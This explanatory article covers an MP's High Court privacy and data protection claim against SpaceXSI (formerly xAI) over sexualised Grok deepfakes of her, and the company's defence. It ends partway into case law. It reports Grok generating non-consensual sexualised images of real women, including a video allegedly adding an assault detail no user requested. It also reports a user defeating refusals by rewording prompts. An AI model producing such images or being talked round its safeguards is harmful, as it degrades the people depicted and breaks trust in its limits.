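# SpaceXSI's defence to Jess Asato's lawsuit over sexualised Grok images

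## What happened and what the lawsuit is about

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, is suing the company behind the Grok chatbot over fake sexualised images of her that users made with Grok in January 2026. In a written defence dated 29 October 2026, the company, SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC (SpaceXSI, formerly xAI), denies breaching her privacy or her data protection rights. The High Court in London has not ruled on the claim.

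SpaceXSI's defence rests mainly on two arguments, according to the Reuters report published in Claims Journal as *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). The company took down the images that broke its terms, including a video depicting a chloroform attack on Asato, but left others online. First, it argues that reasonable people would recognise the remaining images as AI-made and implausible fictions, so Asato has no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. Second, it argues that users wrote the requests to the chatbot and that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Asato replies that SpaceXSI built the system and published the results from an account it controls, so it cannot call itself a bystander.

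### Asato, Grok and a company with three names

Asato is the MP for Lowestoft, according to The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, and she had publicly criticised Grok and its owner, Elon Musk, before the images of her appeared. The law firm AWO acts for her. Another firm, Slaughter and May, says the case is believed to be the first English claim over non-consensual intimate deepfakes. Deepfakes are realistic AI-made pictures or videos of real people.

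Grok is a chatbot that xAI first released in November 2023. It has its own app and website, but the trouble in January centred on its account on X, formerly Twitter. Anyone on X could tag that account in a post, attach or point to a photograph, and ask for a change. The account, which belonged to the company, then posted the altered picture publicly. Older "nudifying" tools gave the user a file, which they might or might not share, but Grok on X made and published the picture in nearly one step.

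The company's name has changed twice since then, so the court papers and news reports are hard to match up. In January 2026 it was called xAI, and it owned X and made Grok. On 2 February SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced that it had bought xAI, in a deal that Fortune (2026) described as bringing together Grok, X and the Starlink satellite business. The AI unit later became SpaceXAI. On 4 October a user on X asked Musk about changing SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and Musk replied, "Yes, we will make that change." President Trump had been pressing for "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The same defendant appears as X.AI LLC in Asato's court papers from the summer and as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC in the October defence.

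### From the bikini requests to the High Court

On 29 December 2025 a new feature on X let users alter real photographs with Grok, The Independent reported. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature rose sharply. A New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 posted in the previous nine days. The typical request, according to Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato’s Grok case*, was "hey @grok put her in a bikini".

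Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by 3 January Grok's account had posted a message about "lapses in safeguards" that it was "urgently fixing". A chatbot wrote the message, or at least posted it, so its value as a statement by the company is doubtful.

Asato joined the public argument on 6 January with a post that called undressing women with AI without their consent "sexual assault designed to degrade and humiliate", according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images*, which draws on her court filing. Around 11 January users started to ask Grok for sexualised images of her. These included pictures of her in a bikini and the chloroform video, made from a television interview she gave. On 12 January she posted that she had not consented and called it "digital sexual abuse". The same day the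 technology secretary told MPs that the material circulating on X was "vile" and illegal (Kendall, 2026, *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*).

These dates fall between two restrictions. Around 8 or 9 January, image generation through Grok's X account became available only to paying users, and on 14 January X announced that Grok would stop putting real people in revealing clothing. If that account produced the pictures of Asato after about 11 January, as she alleges, paying users probably requested them.

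Asato filed her claim on Wednesday 3 June. "It is like somebody has digitally stripped me without my consent," she said in ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026), an Associated Press report. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, backed the action the next day. At that point, most of what the public knew about the case came from press statements, which focused on Grok's design. In Claims Journal's *British Lawmaker Sues Musk’s xAI Over Sexualized Grok Images* (2026), Asato said Grok's ability to make sexualised content was "not an accident, nor misuse" but a choice by its creators.

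Details of the case emerged on 28 July with reports of Asato's particulars of claim, the document that sets out the facts and legal grounds of a claimant's civil case. The claim, number KB-2026-002373, is in the Media and Communications List, the part of the High Court's King's Bench Division that handles privacy, libel and data protection disputes. Asato asks for damages, a declaration that the company acted unlawfully and an order to stop Grok from making images of her. As of 28 July, xAI had not filed a defence and the case had no hearing date.

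SpaceXSI filed its defence three months later, and Reuters reported it on 20 November. Reuters gave no date for a hearing or trial. The exchange of written cases is the latest publicly reported step.

### How many images Grok made

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online abuse, reported on 22 January 2026 that Grok had produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Nearly every account of the affair repeats these figures.

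The CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI tool to classify them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the 20,000 (65 per cent) counted as sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children. Scaled up to all the images Grok produced in that period, this gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that probably showed children.

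These figures are less certain than their exactness suggests. Sampling error could shift the larger number by only about 1 per cent either way. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on a count of only 101. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes by the sorting tool would add to that uncertainty.

The meaning of "sexualised" is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the definition as photorealistic pictures of a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or with imagery of sexual fluids. An ordinary beach picture would qualify, as would Musk's own bikini picture. The CCDH did not look at the prompts, so it could not tell an edited photograph of a real woman from a picture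 of an invented person or one that a user requested of himself.

People tend to leave out those limits when they repeat the figure. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) calls the 3 million images "sexually explicit". In Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes*, a joint statement by more than 100 campaigners and organisations supporting Asato refers to 3 million "non-consensual sexualised images of women and children". The CCDH measured neither explicitness nor consent, and its total includes men.

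Conger and colleagues made an independent estimate for a newspaper. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and then reviewed a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent were sexualised images of women, which comes to 1.8 million over nine days. This is lower than the CCDH's number, but it covers only women and a shorter period, and the reporters meant it to be conservative. Because the CCDH has been in a court fight with Musk since 2023, it is useful to have a separate estimate of the same order of magnitude.

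It is still unknown how many of the pictures showed real people who had not agreed to them. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexualised Grok requests on X, found that most requests involved editing an image of an existing person, and that 54.1 per cent were for sexualised changes of outfit. Because the study was designed to examine non-consensual imagery, it describes how users made such pictures but cannot be used to estimate their share of the 3 million.

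The CCDH's estimate is only context for Asato's case. It covers a period that ended on 8 January, and by her own account the images of her began about three days later, so the estimate does not include them.

### The two legal grounds

Asato relies on two separate areas of English law, misuse of private information and data protection, and she could win on one and lose on the other. Press reports have sometimes treated them as one. The Associated Press, for example, wrote of misuse of private information "under the Data Protection Act".

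Misuse of private information is a civil wrong that judges developed case by case. The claimant must first show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, meaning that a reasonable person in her position would have expected the information to stay private. If she does, the court then weighs her privacy against the rights on the other side, usually freedom of expression, and decides which should prevail. The familiar cases involve something true, such as a medical record or a photograph taken through a window, whereas the images of Asato show scenes that never happened. Her solicitor Lucie Audibert told Computer Weekly that the argument will probably depend on whether a deepfake is an image of the victim in which she has an expectation of privacy. Audibert said that it is one when it looks exactly like her and exists to degrade her. SpaceXSI's point about obvious fakes also concerns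 this first stage. If the court accepted it for a particular image, the claim over that image would fail without any weighing of rights.

The data protection ground comes from legislation, the UK GDPR read together with the Data Protection Act 2018. This law applies to personal data, which means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It places the main duties on the controller, which is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how the data is processed. Processing includes collecting and storing a photograph as well as altering or publishing it. A controller needs a lawful basis for processing and must act fairly and openly. Asato's particulars allege that the company was a controller both in designing, training and instructing Grok and in publishing the images. The company states that it did not determine the prompts, which suggests that the users made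 the decisions that count. That is harder to use as a complete answer because two parties can be controllers of the same data, so showing that a user decided something does not by itself show that the company decided nothing.

### What a defence can and cannot prove

A defence is the defendant's reply to the particulars. English court rules require SpaceXSI to admit each of Asato's allegations, deny it, or say that it can do neither and that she must prove it. It must give reasons for any denial. The company must also confirm that it believes the facts it states, but no judge has tested them and no witness has been questioned about them. SpaceXSI intends to argue that sensible viewers would see the pictures as fiction, and a judge who has looked at them may or may not agree.

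Asato's particulars, including her account of how Grok works, are also allegations. Audibert concedes that the legal team has "very limited information" about how Grok works, because AI companies publish so little about their systems. Much of the missing information would normally come out later, when each side has to disclose relevant documents and put forward its witnesses.

Once a defendant admits a fact in its defence, the claimant no longer has to prove it. Asato says that SpaceXSI has admitted a good deal, including that it rewrote users' requests and added graphic details of its own. If so, those admissions could matter more to the outcome than any of the denials. But she was summarising her opponent's document in a press statement, and the legal effect of the admissions will depend on the company's exact words.

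## Asato's case that Grok's design caused the images

Users of X, not xAI, asked for the pictures of Asato. She alleges that Grok produced what they asked for, and in the video more than they asked for, because of decisions xAI had made about how Grok should behave.

Asato has to make this case under general law because Britain has no AI liability statute. The Online Safety Act 2023 puts duties on platforms such as X, but Audibert told Computer Weekly that the Act gives people no right to sue over breaches. That leaves her with privacy and data protection law. Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI* names Marie Demetriou KC, a senior barrister, as counsel for Asato and mentions signs that similar claims will follow.

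### The images she complains of

Some of the pictures showed Asato in a bikini, with her breasts exaggerated. Others showed her with a swastika or a hammer and sickle, or in a kitchen, pregnant with quintuplets. These descriptions come from her interview with WIRED, as reported in Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026).

The most serious item is the video, in which a group of men surround Asato, and she is chloroformed and her skirt is lifted. It contains no nudity but implies a sexual assault, and her lawyers call it the "Sexual Assault Video". According to JURIST, they allege that no user requested some of what it shows, including her clothing being pulled up. If that is true, the users' requests cannot fully explain the video.

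Asato told Parliament in January that being depicted in a bikini was "much less than many victims have suffered", according to The Standard's *UK MP sues Musk's xAI over fake sexualised images*. She also told WIRED that much of the material about her was not "nudified" and that her objection was to the lack of consent.

That objection applies to every picture, but the law may treat some pictures differently from others. A picture of a politician with a swastika is crude political mockery, and English courts are reluctant to restrict political expression. The chloroform video can't be defended on that ground. Asato could therefore win over some images and lose over others.

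### Why she calls it a design choice

The central allegation by Asato's lawyers is that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that apply to every request, placed no restrictions on sexual images of real adults, so Grok carried out requests that other chatbots would refuse. They also allege that xAI weakened earlier safety filters and, from around 9 January, restricted a "spicy mode" to paying subscribers.

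The comparison with other chatbots probably helps Asato's argument most. If rival systems refused the same requests, xAI could have made Grok refuse them too. The allegation that xAI weakened a filter helps in a similar way, because it implies that xAI already had one.

The paywall is harder to interpret. Asato says the images of her began about two days after xAI introduced it. xAI presumably thought about the feature and decided to keep it before charging for it, which fits her claim that none of this was an accident. But a paywall also reduces the number of users and makes the rest easier to trace, so the company could present it as a precaution.

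Some evidence from outside the lawsuit is consistent with her allegations. Musk asked staff in 2025 to loosen Grok's restrictions because he was unhappy about "over-censoring", and three members of the safety team left soon afterwards, according to a CNN report cited by Computer Weekly. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who is suing the company for wrongful dismissal in the United States, alleges that he repeatedly complained that its neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts. Kim's own lawsuit gives him an interest in being believed. He also left in September 2025, three months before the image-editing feature appeared, so his evidence would bear more on the company's general attitude to safety than on this feature.

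xAI tightened the rules in mid-January, but Reuters found in early February that Grok still made sexualised images of people, even when users said that the subjects had not consented, according to Claims Journal. Asato can use this to argue that the company never fixed the design properly. SpaceXSI could answer that the finding shows how hard image systems are to restrain, so a harmful picture is weak evidence that anyone chose to allow it.

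### The breaches she pleads

To succeed in her claim for misuse of private information, Asato must first show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy. On this point, Audibert argues that a degrading lookalike counts as an image of Asato even though the scene is invented. Asato told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the feeling is not quite the same as being stripped in the street but very similar. A fake bikini picture discloses no fact about her body, so the argument can succeed only if the court protects control over one's likeness as well as secrets.

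If she gets past the first stage, the balance between her privacy and other people's freedom of expression looks favourable to her, at least for the sexual images. 3PB's *Grok around and find out*, a commentary from a barristers' chambers, describes the balance for sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent as "hardly a close call". That may be right about explicit pictures, but it does not settle the matter for a bikini picture or the political ones, and it does not help her with the first stage.

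The data protection claim cites five articles of the UK GDPR, and all five depend on xAI having been a controller of Asato's data. JURIST lists the articles and the main factual allegations without pairing them, so the pairings below are based on what each article requires.

Under the general principles in Article 5, a controller must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, collect it for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them, and use no more than it needs. Fairness depends partly on what the person could reasonably expect. An MP who gives a television interview can expect clips, criticism and jokes, but she would hardly expect a company's software to turn the footage into a depiction of a sexual assault. The controller must also be able to demonstrate that it complied, which helps a claimant whose lawyers know little about how Grok works.

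Article 6 requires a lawful basis for each use of personal data. Consent is one, and Asato says she never gave it. Her public objection on 12 January makes this clearer, but she did not need to object, because silence is not consent. A company in xAI's position would most naturally rely on "legitimate interests" instead. It would have to show that it had a legitimate purpose, that it needed to use the data for that purpose, and that Asato's interests did not override its own. xAI might have been able to show this for image editing in general, but it is difficult to see how it could for the chloroform video.

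Article 9 forbids processing sensitive data, including data about a person's health, political opinions, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The sexual images could count as data about Asato's sex life, the swastika pictures as data about her political opinions, and the pregnancy picture as data about her health. But what these pictures show is false, and an ordinary photograph of someone's face is not in itself sensitive data. She would have to persuade the court that an invented sexual scene "concerns" her sex life. Article 9 looks like the hardest of the five articles for her.

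Under Article 21, a controller that relies on legitimate interests must stop processing a person's data once she objects, unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests or needs the data for legal claims. Asato can point to the reports and lawyers' letters about the images, and to the pictures that stayed online afterwards. The company might reply that a report to X under its content rules is a complaint about a post, not an objection to how Grok's developer handles data. That argument would be less convincing about a letter from a data protection law firm.

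Article 25 comes closest to what Asato says in public. It requires a controller to build data protection into a system, when deciding how the system will work and while it is running. The measures must suit the risks, taking account of cost and what is technically possible. If other chatbots refused these requests, protection was possible in January, and a company that removed limits it already had would struggle to argue that protection was too expensive. But Article 25 does not require perfect prevention, so Asato cannot prove a breach just by showing that Grok made the pictures. It also applies only to controllers, and a firm that just makes software for others to use is not one. Her lawyers therefore allege that xAI was a controller of the design and training as well as of the published images.

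Her lawyers also cite criminal law, including section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which makes it an offence to create a non-consensual intimate image of an adult. Section 66E took effect in February 2026, after Grok made the images of Asato in January, so it did not apply to their creation. It could still matter to her request for an order against future images.

### The architect and the faulty car

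Ravi Naik, who also represents Asato at AWO, argues that the images resulted directly from deliberate choices by xAI's engineers. He says in GB News' *Labour MP launches legal against against Elon Musk's AI firm* that the law must provide a remedy wherever there is a wrong, and that AI should be no exception. Slaughter and May quote the principle behind the claim as "AI developers must answer for the way that they design their tools".

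Naik has compared developers with architects, who answer for the buildings they design. The comparison works in that an architect can be liable for a collapse years later, when other people own and occupy the building. But the occupants don't choose the collapse, whereas each picture of Asato began with a user who wanted it, and that user's decision came between the design and the harm.

xAI has relied on this kind of point elsewhere. In July it sued a man in the United States who, it alleges, used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* summarises its position as being that Grok tried to refuse and a determined user defeated it. That argument needs a safeguard for the user to defeat, and Asato alleges that for sexual images of real adults there was none. If she proves it, her case is quite different from the one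 xAI described in July.

Asato's case is also stronger than the architect comparison suggests, because xAI was closer to the harm than a designer would be. An architect hands over the finished building, whereas xAI kept running Grok, and Grok's own account posted the images. Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* argues from this that the company is "meaningfully responsible", because it supplied both the tool that made the pictures and the means of publishing them.

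Asato compares Grok to a faulty car. A recall may prevent further accidents, she told the Associated Press, but it does nothing for the people the fault has already hurt. Her point was that xAI's restrictions in mid-January could not undo pictures that were already public. She seems right on that narrow point. Later restrictions may affect whether she needs a court order, but they are not a defence to a claim for damages over earlier images.

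The car comparison is weaker as an argument about who is to blame. A driver with faulty brakes wants the car to stop, whereas the users who asked for sexualised pictures of Asato got what they wanted. A sceptic would therefore say that Grok was more like a sound car that someone drove at a pedestrian. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of fault, but Asato has not sued under it.

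The alleged additions to the video weaken the sceptic's answer. If Grok added men lifting Asato's skirt when the user hadn't requested it, the user did not fully control the result. Her comparison is much stronger for those details than for a bikini picture that matches the user's request.

### Reports and removals

Asato and others reported the content to X, which repeatedly rejected their complaints, according to Tech Times UK. Her side says X received the reports in February and refused in March to take the posts down. By then, a picture posted in mid-January would have been public for at least six weeks. Asato says X removed material only after a lawyer contacted it. Six of the 21 posts were still live in late July.

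This is hard to reconcile with what AWO said in June, when she filed the claim. Computer Weekly reported the firm's statement that the offending images had been removed. If the firm meant all 21 posts, the statement was wrong or became wrong within two months.

The October defence suggests a better explanation. In it, SpaceXSI pleads that it removed only the images that, in its view, broke its terms, and left some pictures of Asato online on purpose. If AWO was referring in June only to the worst images, both statements can be true, and the six remaining posts were ones the company considered acceptable. Some of the six may instead be copies that users posted later, but that fits the defence less well.

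If so, the pictures still online are probably the milder ones. SpaceXSI's argument about obvious fakes, as Reuters reported it, concerns those pictures. The video was also public for a time, and taking it down later is not by itself a defence to a claim over that period.

Audibert says other people have had similar trouble. AWO set up a takedown service in June and has received a "substantial number" of inquiries. She told Computer Weekly that X had often ignored direct reports or handled them slowly, and that even lawyers usually needed several rounds of letters to get everything removed. People whose first report succeeded have no reason to contact a law firm, so AWO's experience cannot show how often X fails to act, but it does suggest that Asato's experience was not a single mistake. Naik objects that nobody should have to hire a lawyer to get such a picture taken down.

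### Her reply to the defence

Asato said on 19 November that "SpaceX SI wants to have it both ways", according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal. She said the company admits that it built the model, added graphic details of its own when it rewrote users' requests, took images from all over the internet and posted the results through its own account, but still claims to be "a neutral bystander without legal responsibility".

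The phrase "neutral bystander" comes from her description of the defence, which the public may not have seen. It is not among the few phrases Reuters quotes from the document. The closest is the company's point that it did not determine the prompts.

Defendants routinely admit facts while denying that those facts make them liable, and doing so is not improper. Asato's criticism is stronger if her account of the rewriting is accurate. The company could then be right that it did not determine what users typed, but that denial would not cover the words Grok added to what the image model received.

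The admission about images from the internet could refer to collecting pictures to train Grok, which would bear on whether xAI had a lawful basis for using Asato's photographs before any user mentioned her. It could also mean that Grok found a photograph of her when a user asked for one, in which case the company's system chose the source material. The second reading would help her more in showing who decided how her data was used.

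## SpaceXSI's case that it is not liable

SpaceXSI denies every breach that Asato alleges. The defence does not seem to be public, so outsiders know it from one Reuters report, which Claims Journal carried on 20 November, and from Asato's hostile summary.

Reuters quotes SpaceXSI's lawyers as arguing that "reasonable and sensible persons" would take the images still online to be "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", and that the company "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". In Reuters' paraphrase, SpaceXSI also says that it removed the images that broke its terms, that Asato has no reasonable expectation of privacy in the rest, and that she is not entitled to the court order she wants.

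Reuters's paraphrase is sometimes broader than its quotations. The report opens with the general claim that obviously fictitious content cannot breach anyone's privacy, but the quoted words concern particular pictures of Asato. Reuters also writes that the company denies breaching her data rights "including because" it did not determine the prompts, so the document probably contains other reasons.

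### The images SpaceXSI removed

SpaceXSI says it removed the images of Asato that broke its terms, and Reuters reports that the chloroform video was one of them. The company can therefore present the worst item in the case as a user's breach of rules that it then enforced. The removal could also reduce Asato's damages if she wins, although she says it came only after months of rejected complaints. Removing the video is not an admission that it was unlawful, because platforms often remove lawful material.

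Reuters reports the argument about obvious fakes only for the images that stayed up, so it is unclear how SpaceXSI answers the privacy claim for the period when the video was public. SpaceXSI may make the same argument about the video in a part of the defence that Reuters did not describe. Few viewers would believe that a gang had chloroformed an MP on camera, and a company can consistently ban a scene that it also regards as obvious fiction. But the video was based on a real television interview, and it is odd to call a sexual assault on a woman in public life "implausible".

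SpaceXSI may instead say that a user is to blame for the video. It would then have to answer Asato's allegation that nobody asked for some of what the video shows.

### The images it left online

The argument about obvious fakes is strongest for the political pictures. A viewer learns nothing about Asato from an image of her pregnant with quintuplets, any more than they would from a newspaper cartoon. SpaceXSI could also argue from context, though Reuters does not report this argument. Grok's pictures appeared as replies from an account with Grok's name on it, usually under the request that had prompted them. Anyone who saw a picture there could tell that a chatbot had made it and that a stranger had asked for it.

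Context helps SpaceXSI less once people copy a picture and post it elsewhere. The bikini pictures are also harder to fit into the company's wording, because they are AI-generated and fictitious but a woman in a bikini is plausible. SpaceXSI would have to rely on the setting or the exaggerated anatomy to show that sensible people would not take them for photographs. Even then, it would need to persuade the judge that privacy law protects people only from pictures that viewers might believe are real.

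Satire would be a natural second argument, though Reuters does not report that SpaceXSI has pleaded it. People have long mocked politicians with invented scenes, and a swastika or a hammer and sickle beside an MP is a comment on her politics, however stupid. Satire would fit the argument about obvious fakes, because it depends on an audience that knows the scene is invented. It would be a weak defence of the bikini pictures, because even if a user said he was mocking Asato's campaign against such images, that sounds more like punishing her for the campaign than commenting on it.

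Outside the lawsuit, Musk has repeatedly criticised British internet regulation, including the Online Safety Act, as a risk to free speech, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online in July. Asato is not suing under that Act, so his objection does not directly answer her claim, but it is relevant to the second stage of her privacy claim, if she gets that far.

If the pictures are the users' speech, SpaceXSI can rely on the users' right to mock an MP and on the public's right to see the result. Claiming the pictures as its own expression, however, would weaken the company's argument that the users are the ones responsible for them.

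### The users' choices

SpaceXSI's statement that it did not determine the prompts is probably true if "prompts" means the words that users typed. Users chose Asato and decided how Grok should depict her. This matters legally because it bears on who was the controller of Asato's data. The company can argue that the purpose of each picture was entirely the users', and that xAI wanted people to use an image editor but had no purpose of its own that required a picture of Asato in a bikini.

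A sympathetic lawyer would also point to the tool's lawful uses, although Reuters does not report that the defence does so. People use image editors to repair old family photographs or to put a friend on the moon, and Musk used Grok to put himself in a bikini. If building and running such a tool made a company the controller of every picture it produced, the same might be true of any online photo editor. Judges tend to be wary of rules with such wide consequences.

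Some of the company's critics share part of this view. In Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, the writer says he has "long argued" that users should be liable for their own violations rather than the platform, but complains that xAI leaves out its role in building and promoting the tool.

The company could also argue that no developer can foresee every request. By Conger and colleagues' count, Grok's account was posting nearly half a million images a day, too many for staff to check each one first. The argument is good for the odd details of particular pictures, such as the quintuplets, which nobody at xAI could have predicted. But it is a poor defence for sexualised pictures of women in general, because users had been asking Grok to put women in bikinis for almost two weeks before they turned to Asato, and Grok's account had already posted about "lapses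 in safeguards".

Grok's standing instructions give SpaceXSI some support. According to GDN Online, Asato's lawyers cite one that told Grok not to help anyone "clearly trying to engage in criminal activity", which SpaceXSI can point to as a limit it had set. Her lawyers rely on two other lines, one stating that there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and another lifting restrictions on "fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes". SpaceXSI could reply that "fictional" meant invented characters, so a user who brought in a real MP had gone beyond what was permitted. That argument could apply to the line about dark themes, but the quoted part of the broader line about adult content does not include the word "fictional".

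According to Reuters, SpaceXSI, not its users, decided which pictures stayed up after January. The statement about prompts does not answer a complaint about that decision, so for those pictures SpaceXSI depends much more on the argument that they are obvious fakes.

SpaceXSI could try to argue that X Corp., which runs the social network, was responsible for the later choice. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force from April, described X Corp. as a separate company. But Reuters reported that SpaceXSI's own lawyers said SpaceXSI had removed the images, which makes this argument difficult.

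### xAI's lawsuit against Terry Harwood

The company has explained its view of users' responsibility more fully in a Texas court. On 14 July xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, calls the case one of the first by an AI company against a user for generating explicit material.

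In the 12-page complaint, xAI describes Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). This is close to "neutral bystander" in Asato's statement, which suggests that she did not invent the company's attitude, even if the phrase is hers. The complaint opens with a screenshot of a January post in which Musk warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.

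xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts under false identities and turned ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images without the subjects' consent. He allegedly got past Grok's refusals by repeatedly changing the wording. The Next Web reports that xAI wants damages and a permanent ban on his using the platform. Harwood had not publicly responded to the lawsuit when it was reported, and these remain allegations.

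The Harwood complaint supports blaming the user more strongly than anything publicly known about Asato's case does. Harwood allegedly lied about who he was and put effort into getting the results he wanted, whereas the typical request on X in January was one plain sentence posted publicly. Nothing in Reuters' account of the October defence suggests that the users who targeted Asato had to trick Grok. If they did, SpaceXSI has good reason to say so at trial, and its records of their requests should show it.

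Calling Grok neutral is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the complaint. A tool that refuses some requests because of its owner's rules is not neutral about how people use it. xAI could reasonably reply that it meant neutral between lawful uses, but xAI still decided which requests Grok would refuse.

xAI also used the complaint to show that it polices its users. It said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, leading to at least 244 arrests. Oregon's attorney general has since challenged the quality of that work in a lawsuit of his own. He alleges that of more than 135,000 reports xAI made from 2025 onwards, investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500, because the others lacked necessary information, as Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX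 sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports. All these figures concern children, so they say little about how xAI treated complaints from an adult such as Asato.

### The terms of service

xAI's claim against Harwood rests on its contract with him. Techdirt quotes a clause under which a user must cover the company's losses and legal costs from claims by third parties, including "claims of privacy violation". Lawyers call this an indemnity. xAI wants Harwood to pay if his alleged victims sue the company, although Techdirt found no sign that any of them had.

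An indemnity requires the user to cover the company's costs when someone else makes a claim against it. It does not stop that person, in this case Asato, from claiming, and she never agreed to it. The clause suggests that the company foresaw privacy claims, but it is not an admission of liability, since it also covers the cost of defeating a bad claim. In April, SpaceX warned investors that inquiries into sexualised AI images could expose it to lawsuits and liability, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). The warning is weak evidence of what SpaceX really expects, because companies list every risk they can think of in such documents.

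SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) put the company's position more bluntly. They were updated on 27 October, two days before the date on the defence. Under the terms, "User Content" includes both what a person types and what Grok produces in reply, and the user is responsible for all of it. The terms also state that SpaceXSI is not responsible for this content, which the April version did not. A user who uploads someone's likeness also promises to have obtained every necessary consent.

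The same terms give SpaceXSI a permanent right to use and publish that content "for any purpose", including improving its products. The company needs some right of this kind to run the service, but one this broad makes it harder to claim that only users have purposes of their own, which is central to its argument about prompts.

SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in effect since August, forbids users from undressing real people, altering their likeness to show them "in an intimate or sexual context", or portraying them in a false light. SpaceXSI can cite these bans as evidence that it never wanted such pictures. The bans also seem to cover a bikini picture with exaggerated breasts, and perhaps the swastika. If SpaceXSI left pictures like those online, the truth of its claim to have removed whatever broke its terms depends on which terms it means.

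It probably means X's terms. Both the April and October versions of the consumer terms exclude Grok on X, where users must accept X's terms instead. According to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, X's terms changed on 15 January to make users responsible for "inputs, prompts, outputs" as well as for what they post. Asato says the images of her began around 11 January, so the older terms, which concentrated on content that the user provided, applied for the first few days. SpaceXSI could argue that a prompt is user-provided content, but it would be harder to argue this about a picture that Grok made and posted.

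The company has also used its terms against people who complain. When Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer, sued over Grok images of herself, it countersued almost immediately for breach of the terms, which required disputes to go to court in Texas, Fortune reported. Asato also has an X account, but Reuters does not mention any attempt to move her case to Texas. The tactic has not always worked in America. In September a federal judge in California refused to transfer a group of women's deepfake lawsuit to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

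### The order against future images

Asato wants the court to make SpaceXSI "implement effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok cannot create manipulated images of her. SpaceXSI says she is not entitled to this. Reuters does not report the company's reasons, but the simplest would be that it has broken no law, so the court has nothing to remedy.

If the court found a breach, SpaceXSI could argue that the danger has passed. It made a similar case publicly on 23 November, after Oregon and Virginia sued it over Grok's images. A spokesperson told Silverman that the company had acted promptly to tighten its protections earlier in the year, and that automated classifiers now check every prompt before Grok makes an image and every result afterwards. The spokesperson blamed people who had deliberately broken the terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards".

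That statement helps SpaceXSI on the order but weakens its defence elsewhere, because a company that screens every request and picture has considerable control over what its system makes, whoever writes the prompt. The spokesperson did not say whether the same checks were running in January. Asato can ask why not if they weren't, and if they were, they failed to stop the pictures of her. The promise also refers to "explicit" images of real people, which may not include pictures of them in bikinis.

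The breadth of the order gives SpaceXSI a better objection. As Reuters describes it, the order would cover manipulated images of Asato in general, so it could stop a user from adding a silly hat to her photograph or making the sort of cartoon newspapers print every day. It would also be permanent and would require the company to guarantee the behaviour of image models it has not yet built. A judge who found this excessive could still grant a narrower order, for example one limited to sexual images.

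## Whether an obviously fake picture can breach privacy or data protection law

No English court has decided whether an obviously fake picture can breach the privacy of the person it shows. Slaughter and May (2026) describe the privacy and data protection rules as "untested in the context of generative AI outputs". But judges have ruled on false stories, invented sexual scenes and two actors' faces stuck onto pornographic bodies. Some of those rulings help Asato and others help SpaceXSI.

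### How a court decides what is private

The leading case is *Campbell v. MGN Limited* (2004), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The Daily Mirror had reported that the model Naomi Campbell was going to Narcotics Anonymous meetings, and had printed photographs of her outside one. She had falsely told the public that she didn't take drugs, so her lawyers accepted that the paper could report that she was an addict and was having treatment. She sued over the photographs and the details of the meetings. The Lords found for her by three to two and restored an award of £3,500.

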